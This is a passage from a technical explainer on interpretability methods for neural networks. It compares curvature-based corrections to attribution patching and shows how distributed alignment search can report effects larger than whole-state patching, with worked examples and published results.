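The *multi-step* version divides the patch into $K$ equal steps. It computes the slope and curvature at the start of each step, estimates the change over that step, and adds up the estimates. The remaining error is at most $L\|\delta\|^3/(6K^2)$, so doubling the number of steps cuts this bound to a quarter.

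In the six-input network, every input goes from 1 to 0, so the one-step formula becomes $f'(1) - \tfrac{1}{2}f''(1)$, where $f$ is the input's own term. This gives $2 - 1 = 1$ for $b$ and $-3 + 4 = 1$ for $d$. Both match the true effects exactly, and the correction restores the positive sign of $d$. For $c$ it gives $1 + 0.75 = 1.75$, still less than half of the true effect of 4.

| Input | True effect | Gradient | One HVP step | Five HVP steps | Five slopes, EAP-IG's spacing | Five slopes, midpoints |
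|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| $b$ | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| $c$ | 4 | 1 | 1.75 | 3.61 | 2.80 | 3.86 |
| $d$ | 1 | −3 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Relative error | | 100% | 28% | 5% | 28% | 2% |

The terms for $b$ and $d$ are quadratic, so their curvature is constant. The term for $c$ saturates. Its slope is 1 at the clean end and 16 at the corrupted end, but extrapolating from the curvature at the clean end gives a final slope of only 2.5. More severe saturation makes that curvature even less informative. For the attention weight in the previous section whose input moved from 6 to −1, the correction raises the estimate from 0.07 to only 0.31, while the exact effect is 2.91.

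Integrating along the path recovers all four effects because it includes the steep slopes near the corrupted end. With only a few points, their placement matters. EAP-IG's formula puts them at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, so it never samples the steepest stretch. Points in the middle of each fifth of the path do much better with the same number of gradients. Averaging just the two end slopes is exact for $b$ and $d$ but gives 8.5 for $c$. (The inputs in this network don't interact, so moving them together or separately makes no difference.)

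### How well the curvature correction works

Zhang and Wang scored the corrections by top-5 relative error, with exact patching of attention heads as the reference.

| Model and task | Uncorrected | One HVP step | Five HVP steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | not run |
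| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% | 40.57% |
| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 68.65% | 65.58% | 64.41% | 63.91% |

Five HVP steps removed more than 80 per cent of the error on IOI in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. Integrated gradients with ten points needs the same number of backward passes. Zhang and Wang compared the two methods statistically on nine tasks. The methods tied on seven, and the multi-step correction did better on the other two.

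In Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubled the error on IOI. Zhang and Wang attribute this to patches that are too large for the expansion. For example, if the metric is four times an attention weight, and that weight is a sigmoid whose input moves from 1.3 to −5.7, the exact effect is 3.13 and the gradient estimate is 4.71. The curve bends sharply at the clean end, and a single step applies that curvature over the whole distance, which gives an estimate of 14.1. Five steps give 3.26.

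On factual recall, the two methods agree closely with each other but stay 41 or 64 per cent away from the reference, even though both should approach the exact effect as the number of points grows. On IOI in Pythia-410M, using 35 points instead of ten raised the error of integrated gradients slightly, from 17.26 to 18.47 per cent, so a shortage of points doesn't seem to be the problem. A more likely cause is a mismatch between the estimates and the reference, for example in the positions patched or in numerical precision. If so, part of the 69 per cent error reported for the uncorrected estimates also comes from this mismatch rather than from approximation.

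The results are more favourable for the typical head, which has almost no effect. One HVP step reduced the median relative error over all heads from 4.1 to 1.1 per cent in Pythia-410M and from 7.4 to 0.8 per cent in Gemma-2-2B.

### Flagging unreliable estimates

The same product also gives a warning sign. Zhang and Wang's *reliability score* compares the size of the correction with the size of the estimate:

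$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H\,\delta|}{2\,|\text{estimate}|}$$

A high score means an unreliable estimate, despite the name. In the six-input network, the scores are 0 for $a$, 0.5 for $b$, 0.75 for $c$ and 1.33 for $d$. A threshold of 0.3 flags exactly the three inputs with wrong estimates.

The score separates good estimates from bad ones less cleanly in real networks. Zhang and Wang tested it on 3,600 estimates for heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, counting an estimate as bad if its relative error was above 50 per cent. At a threshold of 0.3, the score flagged 40 per cent of all estimates, including 89 per cent of the bad ones (its recall), but only 36 per cent of flagged estimates were bad (its precision). These figures imply that about 16 per cent of all estimates were bad, so a flagged estimate was a little over twice as likely to be bad as one picked at random.

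*Selective correction* applies the HVP only to flagged components. On IOI in GPT-2 small, with a threshold of 0.1, Zhang and Wang report 97 per cent of the full improvement for 28 per cent of the computation, though the latter figure apparently excludes scoring the components. The score's numerator is twice the correction, so scoring every component already gives the one-step correction for each.

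The score is more useful for deciding where to run exact patches. It was 1.32 for L4H11, the IOI head that attribution patching ranks far too low. The one-step correction moved this head up only to 12th, while its true rank is 7th, and one forward pass would have given the exact value.

### Separate and shared corrections

Correcting one component with its own HVP takes one forward and two backward passes, or about as much compute as five exact patches. The result is still an estimate. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* measured this for the MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 per layer. All methods in the table except the first and last corrected or exactly measured 256 neurons, or as many as fitted in the same time. The figures are for IOI.

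| Method | Relative error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| Exact patches for the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| One HVP step | 1.32% | 18.7 |
| Five HVP steps | 1.31% | 169 |
| Integrated gradients, eight points | 1.31% | 147 |
| GUIDED-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Exact patches for all neurons | 0 | 125 |

Patching all 14,336 neurons exactly took less time than correcting 256 of them with five HVP steps. Better batching might narrow the gap, but correcting each neuron separately would still take more passes than patching it exactly.

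Zhang and Wang describe computing one product for all components, with each component taking its own part of the result. This correction takes little compute, but like EAP-IG it changes the estimand, because each component's part now includes terms for how its patch interacts with every other patch. In the AND gate, the gradient estimate for $a$ is already exact at 1, and the curvature with respect to $a$ alone is zero. The shared product still subtracts ½ because $b$ is changing too, which leaves ½, the Shapley value.

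The interaction terms can be much larger than the curvature needed for the correction. In Qwen3-8B on IOI, with all 1,152 heads included, the combined size of a typical head's interaction terms was 77 times its own curvature. One remedy is to give each component's patch a random sign, compute the shared product, and then reverse the signs. Over many repetitions, the interaction terms average to zero. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* used eight such repetitions per calibration prompt and reduced the error in average effects on factual recall by 46 per cent.

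### Recomputing or changing the backward pass

Kramár and colleagues share the cost differently. Their method, AtP\*, fixes two specific failures of attribution patching.

The first fix deals with saturated attention. It combines a head's query or key from the corrupted run with everything else from the clean run, recomputes the attention weights exactly, and multiplies the change in the weights by the gradient of the metric with respect to them. In the saturated example, this gives the exact effect, 2.91. Doing this for all the queries and keys in the model takes less computation than two forward passes. The estimate is still linear in everything after the attention weights, so later nonlinear steps can still cause errors.

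The second fix, *GradDrop*, deals with paths that cancel. It blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, recomputes all the estimates, and combines them:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{L-1} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \big|\,\text{estimate with layer } \ell \text{ blocked}\,\big|$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers. This takes $L$ backward passes, or about half as many if the implementation reuses intermediate results.

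Suppose errors have shrunk the estimate to 0.03 for the component with a direct contribution of 3.0 and an indirect one of −2.7. The model has 12 layers, and the whole indirect path runs through one of them. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 3.0, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.03. The GradDrop score is $3.3/11 = 0.30$, which happens to equal the exact effect. But if the original estimate had been exactly 0.30, GradDrop would have changed it to 0.55. The absolute values also make every score positive. GradDrop moves components up from the bottom of a ranking, but its scores should not be read as effects.

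Zhang and Wang report that AtP\* lowered the median error for heads in Pythia-410M only from 4.4 to 2.9 per cent, while one HVP step lowered it to 1.0 per cent. This is weak evidence about AtP\* itself, because they wrote their own version and their description of it doesn't match the original. For example, they describe GradDrop as suppressing gradients from components whose activation region changes.

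Other methods keep attribution patching's formula but change how the gradient passes backwards through the network. *RelP* (2025) introduces *relevance patching*, which replaces the gradient with coefficients from different propagation rules. On 100 IOI prompts, it correlated better with exact patching than the plain gradient did, particularly for the residual stream and MLP outputs, where attribution patching does badly. The comparison used Pearson correlation, which doesn't test whether the estimated effects are the right size.

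*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) presents *Gradient Interaction Modifications* (GIM), the previously mentioned method by Joakim Edin and colleagues. GIM adjusts the softmax temperature in the backward pass, treats the layer normalisation scale as fixed, and normalises the gradients. It is designed to find faithful circuits, and the paper reports state-of-the-art results on that task.

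Against exact single-head effects, GIM did worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of Zhang and Wang's 13 tasks. On IOI in GPT-2 small, it raised the top-5 error from 18 to 55 per cent. (In a smaller test on Pythia-410M it lowered the median error over all heads, from 4.4 to 2.6 per cent, so the harm seems concentrated in the heads with large effects.)

GIM's purpose probably explains the poor result. In the earlier example of two positions that hold the same name, lowering one attention score made little difference to the total attention on the name unless the other was lowered too. A method that allows for this kind of backup should give each position a substantial score, because a circuit that leaves out both will fail. That score counts as a large error if the reference is a single patch, because patching one position alone has little effect.

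### Learning the errors from a few exact patches

GUIDED-AP, the method that *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* proposes, doesn't model the cause of the errors. It measures some of them and assumes that others are similar. For one layer and one prompt, it works as follows:

1. Compute the attribution patching estimates and sort the components by absolute value.
2. Divide the list into eight equal groups and draw eight components at random from each.
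3. Patch these 64 components exactly and find the median of exact effect minus estimate.
4. Use another 192 exact patches on the components with the largest estimates.
5. Report the exact value for the 256 measured components, and add the median error to the estimate for each of the others.

The natural alternative is to use all the time for exact patching of the largest estimates. Compared with that, GUIDED-AP had 17 per cent lower mean absolute error on IOI in Gemma-2-9B, 20 per cent lower on subject–verb agreement and 26 per cent lower on factual recall. It also helped in two larger models. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, exact patching of the largest estimates took 6 to 15 times as long as GUIDED-AP to reach the same relative error.

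The error was already small before these reductions. On IOI in Gemma-2-9B, uncorrected attribution patching had a relative error of about 1.5 per cent, far below the errors for whole layers or important heads.

The shared error also seems to be partly numerical. When the researchers recomputed the reference effects with a more precise final step, the improvement on IOI fell from 17 to 10 per cent. Each exact effect is the same clean value minus a patched value, so a rounding error in the clean value shifts all the effects equally. Using a median can correct that shift, but it doesn't help explain how the network works.

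A shared correction can make estimates worse when the measured errors differ from the unmeasured ones. Suppose a tester can run only one exact patch on the six-input network, uses it on $d$, which has the largest estimate, and finds that estimate 4 too low. Adding 4 to all the others would change the estimate for $a$ from 2, which is correct, to 6 and give the two unconnected inputs estimated effects of 4. The median error over all six inputs is 0, so the right shared correction is 0.

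The shift also increased the error in eight of nine language-model settings when the researchers calculated the median from the 256 largest estimates instead of a representative sample. On IOI in Gemma-2-9B, the error almost doubled. Even a good shift can reverse the sign of any estimate smaller than the shift, and the paper doesn't check whether the signs are correct.

GUIDED-AP learns a separate correction for each component's average effect over many prompts. The researchers took 1,600 exact measurements on 50 calibration prompts, calculated the mean error for each attention head they measured, and added it to that head's average estimate on 100 new prompts. On factual recall, this reduced the error in the average effects by 75 per cent in Qwen3-8B and 79 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B, without any exact patches on the new prompts. The measurements covered only 13 to 18 per cent of the heads,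 so a few heads must have caused most of the error.

On IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, the same procedure increased the error by 52 per cent. The paper suggests selection bias as the explanation, because the procedure measures a head mainly on prompts where the head's estimate is large, and the error on those prompts may differ from the error on others. Adding a correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true mean error and is less than twice its size. On subject–verb agreement, the procedure had no clear benefit in either model.

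Where the correction helped, the calibration was worth the time only after about 500 to 2,700 prompts. For shorter analyses, exact patches on the prompts themselves were a better use of that time.

### Choosing a correction

The first of these cases that applies settles the choice:

1. **The budget covers every exact patch.** Patch everything and skip the corrections. This covers almost all known-mechanism models, which have few components.
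2. **Only the largest effects matter.** Rank by attribution patching and patch exactly from the top. Recompute the attention weights for queries and keys. Kramár and colleagues recommend adding GradDrop for a single pair of prompts, but not for averages over many pairs.
3. **The scores will only select a circuit.** Use EAP-IG or GIM, judge the circuit by its faithfulness, and don't publish the scores as effect sizes.
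4. **Every component needs a size on one prompt.** Use GUIDED-AP with a representative sample of at least 32 components. Leave out the shift if the sampled errors have no common sign.
5. **Every component needs an average over thousands of prompts.** Learn a correction for each component, but choose the calibration prompts at random for each one instead of by the size of its estimate. This costs some efficiency and avoids the bias that probably caused the failure on IOI.

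The list omits HVP corrections and single-component integrated gradients because exact patches take less compute, but both are still useful for diagnosis. If five steps fix an estimate that one step doesn't, the curvature changes along the patch. If neither fixes it, the estimate and the reference may correspond to different interventions.

The fourth and fifth cases need a set of about 50 exact effects, drawn from both large and small estimates and kept out of the fitting. Comparing the relative error and sign agreement on this set before and after the correction shows whether the correction helped. If it makes either one worse, the uncorrected estimates should be published. A correction that passes this test has reduced only the approximation error.

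## When a learned intervention reports more than the network does

Distributed alignment search (DAS) runs the model for every effect it reports, so its measurements have no approximation error. However, it learns what to patch by training, and the training can find a patch with a larger effect than the network produces. The measured effect of such a patch is exact, but it overstates what the mechanism contributes.

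### How DAS works

A network may store a variable as a pattern across many neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DAS to find such patterns. The paper gives the example of a small network that computes the AND of two inputs. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" if the neurons' values add up to more than 1.8.

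On the input (0, 1), the neurons are −0.34 and 0.94 and the answer is "false". Copying the first neuron's value from a run on (1, 1) raises their sum only to 1.54, so the answer stays "false". It would have become "true" if the first neuron held the first input. Copying the part of the state that lies along the direction (0.94, 0.34) from the same run raises the sum to 1.88, and the answer becomes "true".

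In a trained network, nobody knows the direction in advance, so DAS learns it. For a single direction $d$ of length 1, the procedure is:

1. Choose a site, such as the residual stream at one token after one layer, and start with a random $d$.
2. Run the model on a *base* input and a *source* input that call for different answers, and store their states at the site, $h_b$ and $h_s$.
3. Run the base input again, but replace the part of its state along $d$ with the source's. With $\Delta = h_s - h_b$, the new state is $h_b + (d \cdot \Delta)\,d$.
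4. Compute a loss, usually the cross-entropy of the source's answer, which falls as that answer becomes more probable.
5. Adjust $d$ to lower the loss, leave the model's weights alone, and repeat over many pairs.
6. Measure the effect of the final $d$ on new pairs.

DAS learns a rotation of the whole state to swap several directions at once. A variant in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) also learns how many directions to swap.

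The base input is the clean input, and the source input is the corrupted one. The metric is the base answer's logit minus the source answer's logit. A positive effect means that the patch moved the output towards the source's answer.

### The puzzle and a reference

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compares seven ways of choosing a direction on 29 grammar tasks and nine sizes of the Pythia language model. In one task, the model should continue "The author near the senators" with "is" and "The authors near the senators" with "are". A method's score is its effect at the best place in the sentence, averaged over layers. In Pythia-410M, DAS scored 10.24, compared with 3.69 for a linear probe, a classifier trained to read the feature from the state.

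Arora and colleagues were wary of DAS's higher scores because the method can also learn to make a model give arbitrary answers. When they adjusted the scores using a control task with arbitrary labels, the probe scored higher than DAS in every model with 160 million parameters or more.

CausalGym also scores a patch that replaces the whole state. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) divided the DAS scores by these whole-state scores and found median ratios of 2.1 to 3.1, depending on model size. So patching one direction of the state seems to have two or three times the effect of patching the entire state, which includes that direction.

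Tanyel and Ayvaz compare every learned effect with the effect of *whole-state patching*, which is ordinary activation patching of the entire state at the same site and involves no training. At the *readout*, the residual stream at the last token after the last layer, the effect of whole-state patching follows from the architecture. Only the final normalisation and the conversion to logits come afterwards, and both depend only on this state. Patching in the source run's state must therefore produce the source run's output, so the effect is exactly the total effect $T$ of replacing the whole input, whatever the mechanism. They call a learned effect *inflated* if it exceeds the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, and call the difference the *excess*.

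### Why a part can exceed the whole

Let $w$ be the gradient, with respect to the state, of the source answer's logit minus the base answer's. Patching along $d$ changes the state by $(d \cdot \Delta)\,d$, so to first order

$$\text{effect}(d) = (w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{effect}(\text{whole state}) = w \cdot \Delta$$

If $d_1, \dots, d_n$ are perpendicular directions that together span the state, then

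$$\sum_i (w \cdot d_i)(d_i \cdot \Delta) = w \cdot \Delta$$

because a dot product is the same in any set of perpendicular axes. One direction can exceed the whole only if the others add up to a negative number.

Take $w = (2, 1)$ and $\Delta = (2, -3)$, so that the whole state has an effect of $4 - 3 = 1$.

| Direction $d$ | $w \cdot d$ | $d \cdot \Delta$ | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate, (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
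| Second coordinate, (0, 1) | 1 | −3 | −3 |
| Best direction, (0.97, −0.26) | 1.68 | 2.70 | 4.53 |
| Perpendicular to the best, (0.26, 0.97) | 1.48 | −2.39 | −3.53 |

Both pairs of perpendicular directions add up to 1. The best direction lies halfway between the directions of $w$ and $\Delta$, and its effect is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(w \cdot \Delta + \|w\|\,\|\Delta\|\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \sqrt{65}\right) \approx 4.53$$

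Attribution patching estimates $w \cdot \Delta$, the effect of the whole state. An attribution score of 1 and a DAS effect of 4.53 at the same site can both be correct because they measure different quantities.

A part can legitimately have a larger effect than the whole when another part opposes it. If the two coordinates held separate features, the first would contribute 4 and the second −3, much as the Name Movers and Negative Name Movers work against each other in the IOI circuit. But an excess can also appear when no feature opposes the behaviour. In an example from Tanyel and Ayvaz, $w = (1, 1)$ and $\Delta = (1, 0)$, so the input changes only the first coordinate and the whole state has an effect of 1. The best direction has an effect of 1.21, because patching along it also moves the second coordinate by 0.35, and the output depends on that coordinate too.

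A single direction normally has to work for many pairs. Its mean effect is $d^\top A\, d$, where $A$ is the average of $\tfrac12(w\Delta^\top + \Delta w^\top)$ over the pairs. The mean effect can take any value between the smallest and largest eigenvalues of $A$. The mean effect of whole-state patching is the sum of all the eigenvalues. Training that rewards a larger effect pushes $d$ towards the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue.

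If every pair contrasts the same two answers, the gradients at the readout share almost exactly one direction. The largest possible effect, as a multiple of $T$, then depends only on the angle $\theta$ between that direction and the mean change of the state:

$$\frac{\text{largest effect}}{T} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7 degrees, for which the formula gives 3.3. In thirteen models, the formula's predictions, made before they trained any direction, were within a median of 2.1 to 5.6 per cent of the largest effect they could find.

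### Changing only the loss

One task uses film reviews such as "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it." The source input replaces the two sentiment words with negative ones, and the model must continue "This movie is" with "great" or "terrible". In Qwen2.5-0.5B, DAS with cross-entropy had an effect of $3.0\,T$ at the readout. Across six small models, the effect ranged from 2.0 to $4.8\,T$.

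Cross-entropy encourages this overshoot. If the model gives "terrible" a probability of 0.7 on the source input, copying the whole readout produces exactly 0.7. But the loss keeps falling until the probability reaches 1, so training pushes the intervention toward probabilities above the network's 0.7.

The main test covered 1,168 combinations of fourteen models and 90 tasks. DAS trained with cross-entropy gave effects significantly above $T$ in 1,103 of them, with per-model medians from $1.64\,T$ to $3.00\,T$. Tanyel and Ayvaz then trained DAS from the same random starts on the same pairs, but penalised the squared difference between each pair's effect and its total effect. The resulting effects differed from $T$ by a median of 3.0 per cent.

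Only the loss changed, so it must account for most of the excess. The second version had $T$ as its target, so it is not an independent measurement of $T$. The two results show that the same state contains directions with very different effects, and that the loss determines which one DAS finds.

They also tested two other explanations. One was that a second feature might change along with the one under study and push the output back, making the whole-state effect too small. Some CausalGym pairs change the noun as well as its number, for example from "senators" to "minister". The excess was about the same on pairs that changed only the number, and changing only the noun had an average effect of zero. The other explanation was that DAS might be overfitting its training examples. But on IOI sentences from new templates, it still exceeded $T$ in all 13 cases with two possible names. The excess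 often disappeared when the test pairs used a different grammatical construction from the training pairs.

A single learned direction can also understate the effect. When the IOI sentences used twenty names, different pairs needed different changes to the output, and cross-entropy DAS with one direction reached only about $0.2\,T$. With 16 directions, it exceeded $T$ again.

### CausalGym again

Tanyel and Ayvaz found that CausalGym's released code mistakenly swaps the token positions of the base and source inputs, which affects 19 of the 29 tasks. On the other ten, DAS scored above whole-state patching in all 90 combinations of task and model size, while the other methods did so in 76 of 600 cases.

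They then corrected the code and reran the 19 affected tasks on the five smallest models. Linear probes rose to between 0.96 and 1.00 times the whole-state score, and the difference of means, which uses the direction between the average states for the two answers, rose to between 0.96 and 0.98. Neither method uses the patch's effect to choose its direction. DAS does, and it scored 1.9 to 3.7 times as much as whole-state patching. Its first place in the ranking therefore doesn't show that it finds the feature more accurately.

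Some published scores above 100 per cent are not reliable evidence of inflation. An earlier paper reported that a DAS direction for sentiment had 109.8 per cent of the effect of whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the experiment and got 114.7 per cent, but with a 95 per cent interval from 85 to 137.

### Inside the network

At most sites before the readout, information can also reach the output through other token positions, so the effect of whole-state patching is not exactly $T$ and the tester has to measure it. In six models, the effect of cross-entropy DAS was significantly above that of whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 sites.

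For example, whole-state patching at the verb of the film review in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B had an effect of $0.09\,T$, while DAS at the same place had an effect of $0.86\,T$. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention weights at their base values, the DAS effect fell to $0.09\,T$. The learned direction had made later heads attend more to the verb, and copying the whole state does not have this effect.

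Replacing cross-entropy with a squared error helps only if the target is appropriate for the site. At sites inside the network, DAS trained to match $T$ still overshot the whole-state effect by a median of $0.09\,T$. When DAS was trained to match the site's own whole-state effect instead, the learned effects stayed close to that effect.

### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, had already proposed how a learned patch can mislead. A direction can combine two unrelated parts: a *disconnected* part, which changes with the input but has no effect on later layers, and a *dormant* part, which could affect the output but hardly changes on normal inputs. Patching along this direction uses the change in the disconnected part to move the dormant one.

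Patching can produce an effect of the right size through a neuron that the network doesn't use to carry the signal. A small network built to show this maps an input $x$ to hidden neurons $(x, 0, x)$. Its output is the third neuron minus twice the second, which equals $x$, so only the third neuron carries the signal to the output. Suppose the base input is 1, the source input is 5, and we patch along the direction $(1, -1, 0)$. The hidden state changes from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, -2, 1)$, and the output becomes $1 - 2(-2) = 5$, the same as for an input of 5. The change in output comes entirely from the second neuron, which is 0 on every input without patching.

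In GPT-2 small, DAS was trained to find the signal for which name comes first in an IOI sentence. The search covered the MLP of layer 8, which earlier analysis had found to play no significant part in the task, and the residual stream after that layer. A fall of 100 per cent in the table means that, on average, the preference for the right name has vanished.

| What the patch replaces | Fall in logit difference | Answers reversed |
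|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that later layers ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

The direction in the MLP has a large effect, even though swapping the whole activation slightly helps the right answer. When DAS was trained on the activations of an MLP with random weights and the resulting change was added to the real MLP's output, the effect was even larger, so the MLP's learned weights are not needed to produce a large effect.

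Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They point out that the test of removing the ignored part can condemn a genuine direction. In the small network, the third neuron keeps only 20 per cent of its effect under this test. By the same calculation, the misleading direction keeps 40 per cent, so the test favours the wrong one. (Rescaling what remains to length 1 restores the full effect of both, and then the test can't separate them at all.)

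Wu and colleagues also consider a search failed if the direction it finds reverses only 4.2 per cent of answers. A patch can halve the logit difference without changing any answers, for instance by moving the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts, which risks overfitting. Wu and colleagues would regard well-supported cases as evidence of hidden causal structure.

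Their objections weaken the claim that DAS had found a convincing but false feature, but they don't make 46.7 per cent a valid measure of what the MLP contributes. The comparison with the whole activation gives −8 per cent and doesn't depend on the disputed test.

The residual-stream results show that a direction can have an inflated effect without being misleading. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual-stream direction faithful to the model, partly because the S-Inhibition Heads write to it, but its effect is larger than that of the whole residual stream.

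### What to report beside a learned effect

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose three steps:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, with an interval. Inside the network, also measure how much the site adds when the state at one other place in the same layer is patched too, and use the setting that gives the larger effect on the training pairs.
2. Report the learned effect as a multiple of this reference. If the interval for the ratio lies above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that the training selected.
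3. If the reference is not clearly above zero but the learned effect is, don't treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

They also recommend repeating the measurement with later attention weights held fixed. The whole check takes at most five patched runs per test pair and needs no gradients.

Inside the network, a site may be in use even when its reference is near zero. The check patches at most one other place, so it would miss a site that two others back up. It also copies the state only at the last token of a phrase, so it misses anything that earlier tokens alone carry. The effect of whole-state patching at a single site can also exceed $T$. It reached 122 per cent in Pythia-410M when the patch covered only the review's adjective and verb.

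A ratio of 1 doesn't show that the direction is right. The misleading direction in the small network has exactly the same effect as the whole state, so its ratio would also be 1. To catch it, a tester has to know which direction the network uses. In a Tracr model, the tester can measure the angle between the learned direction and the variable's known subspace.
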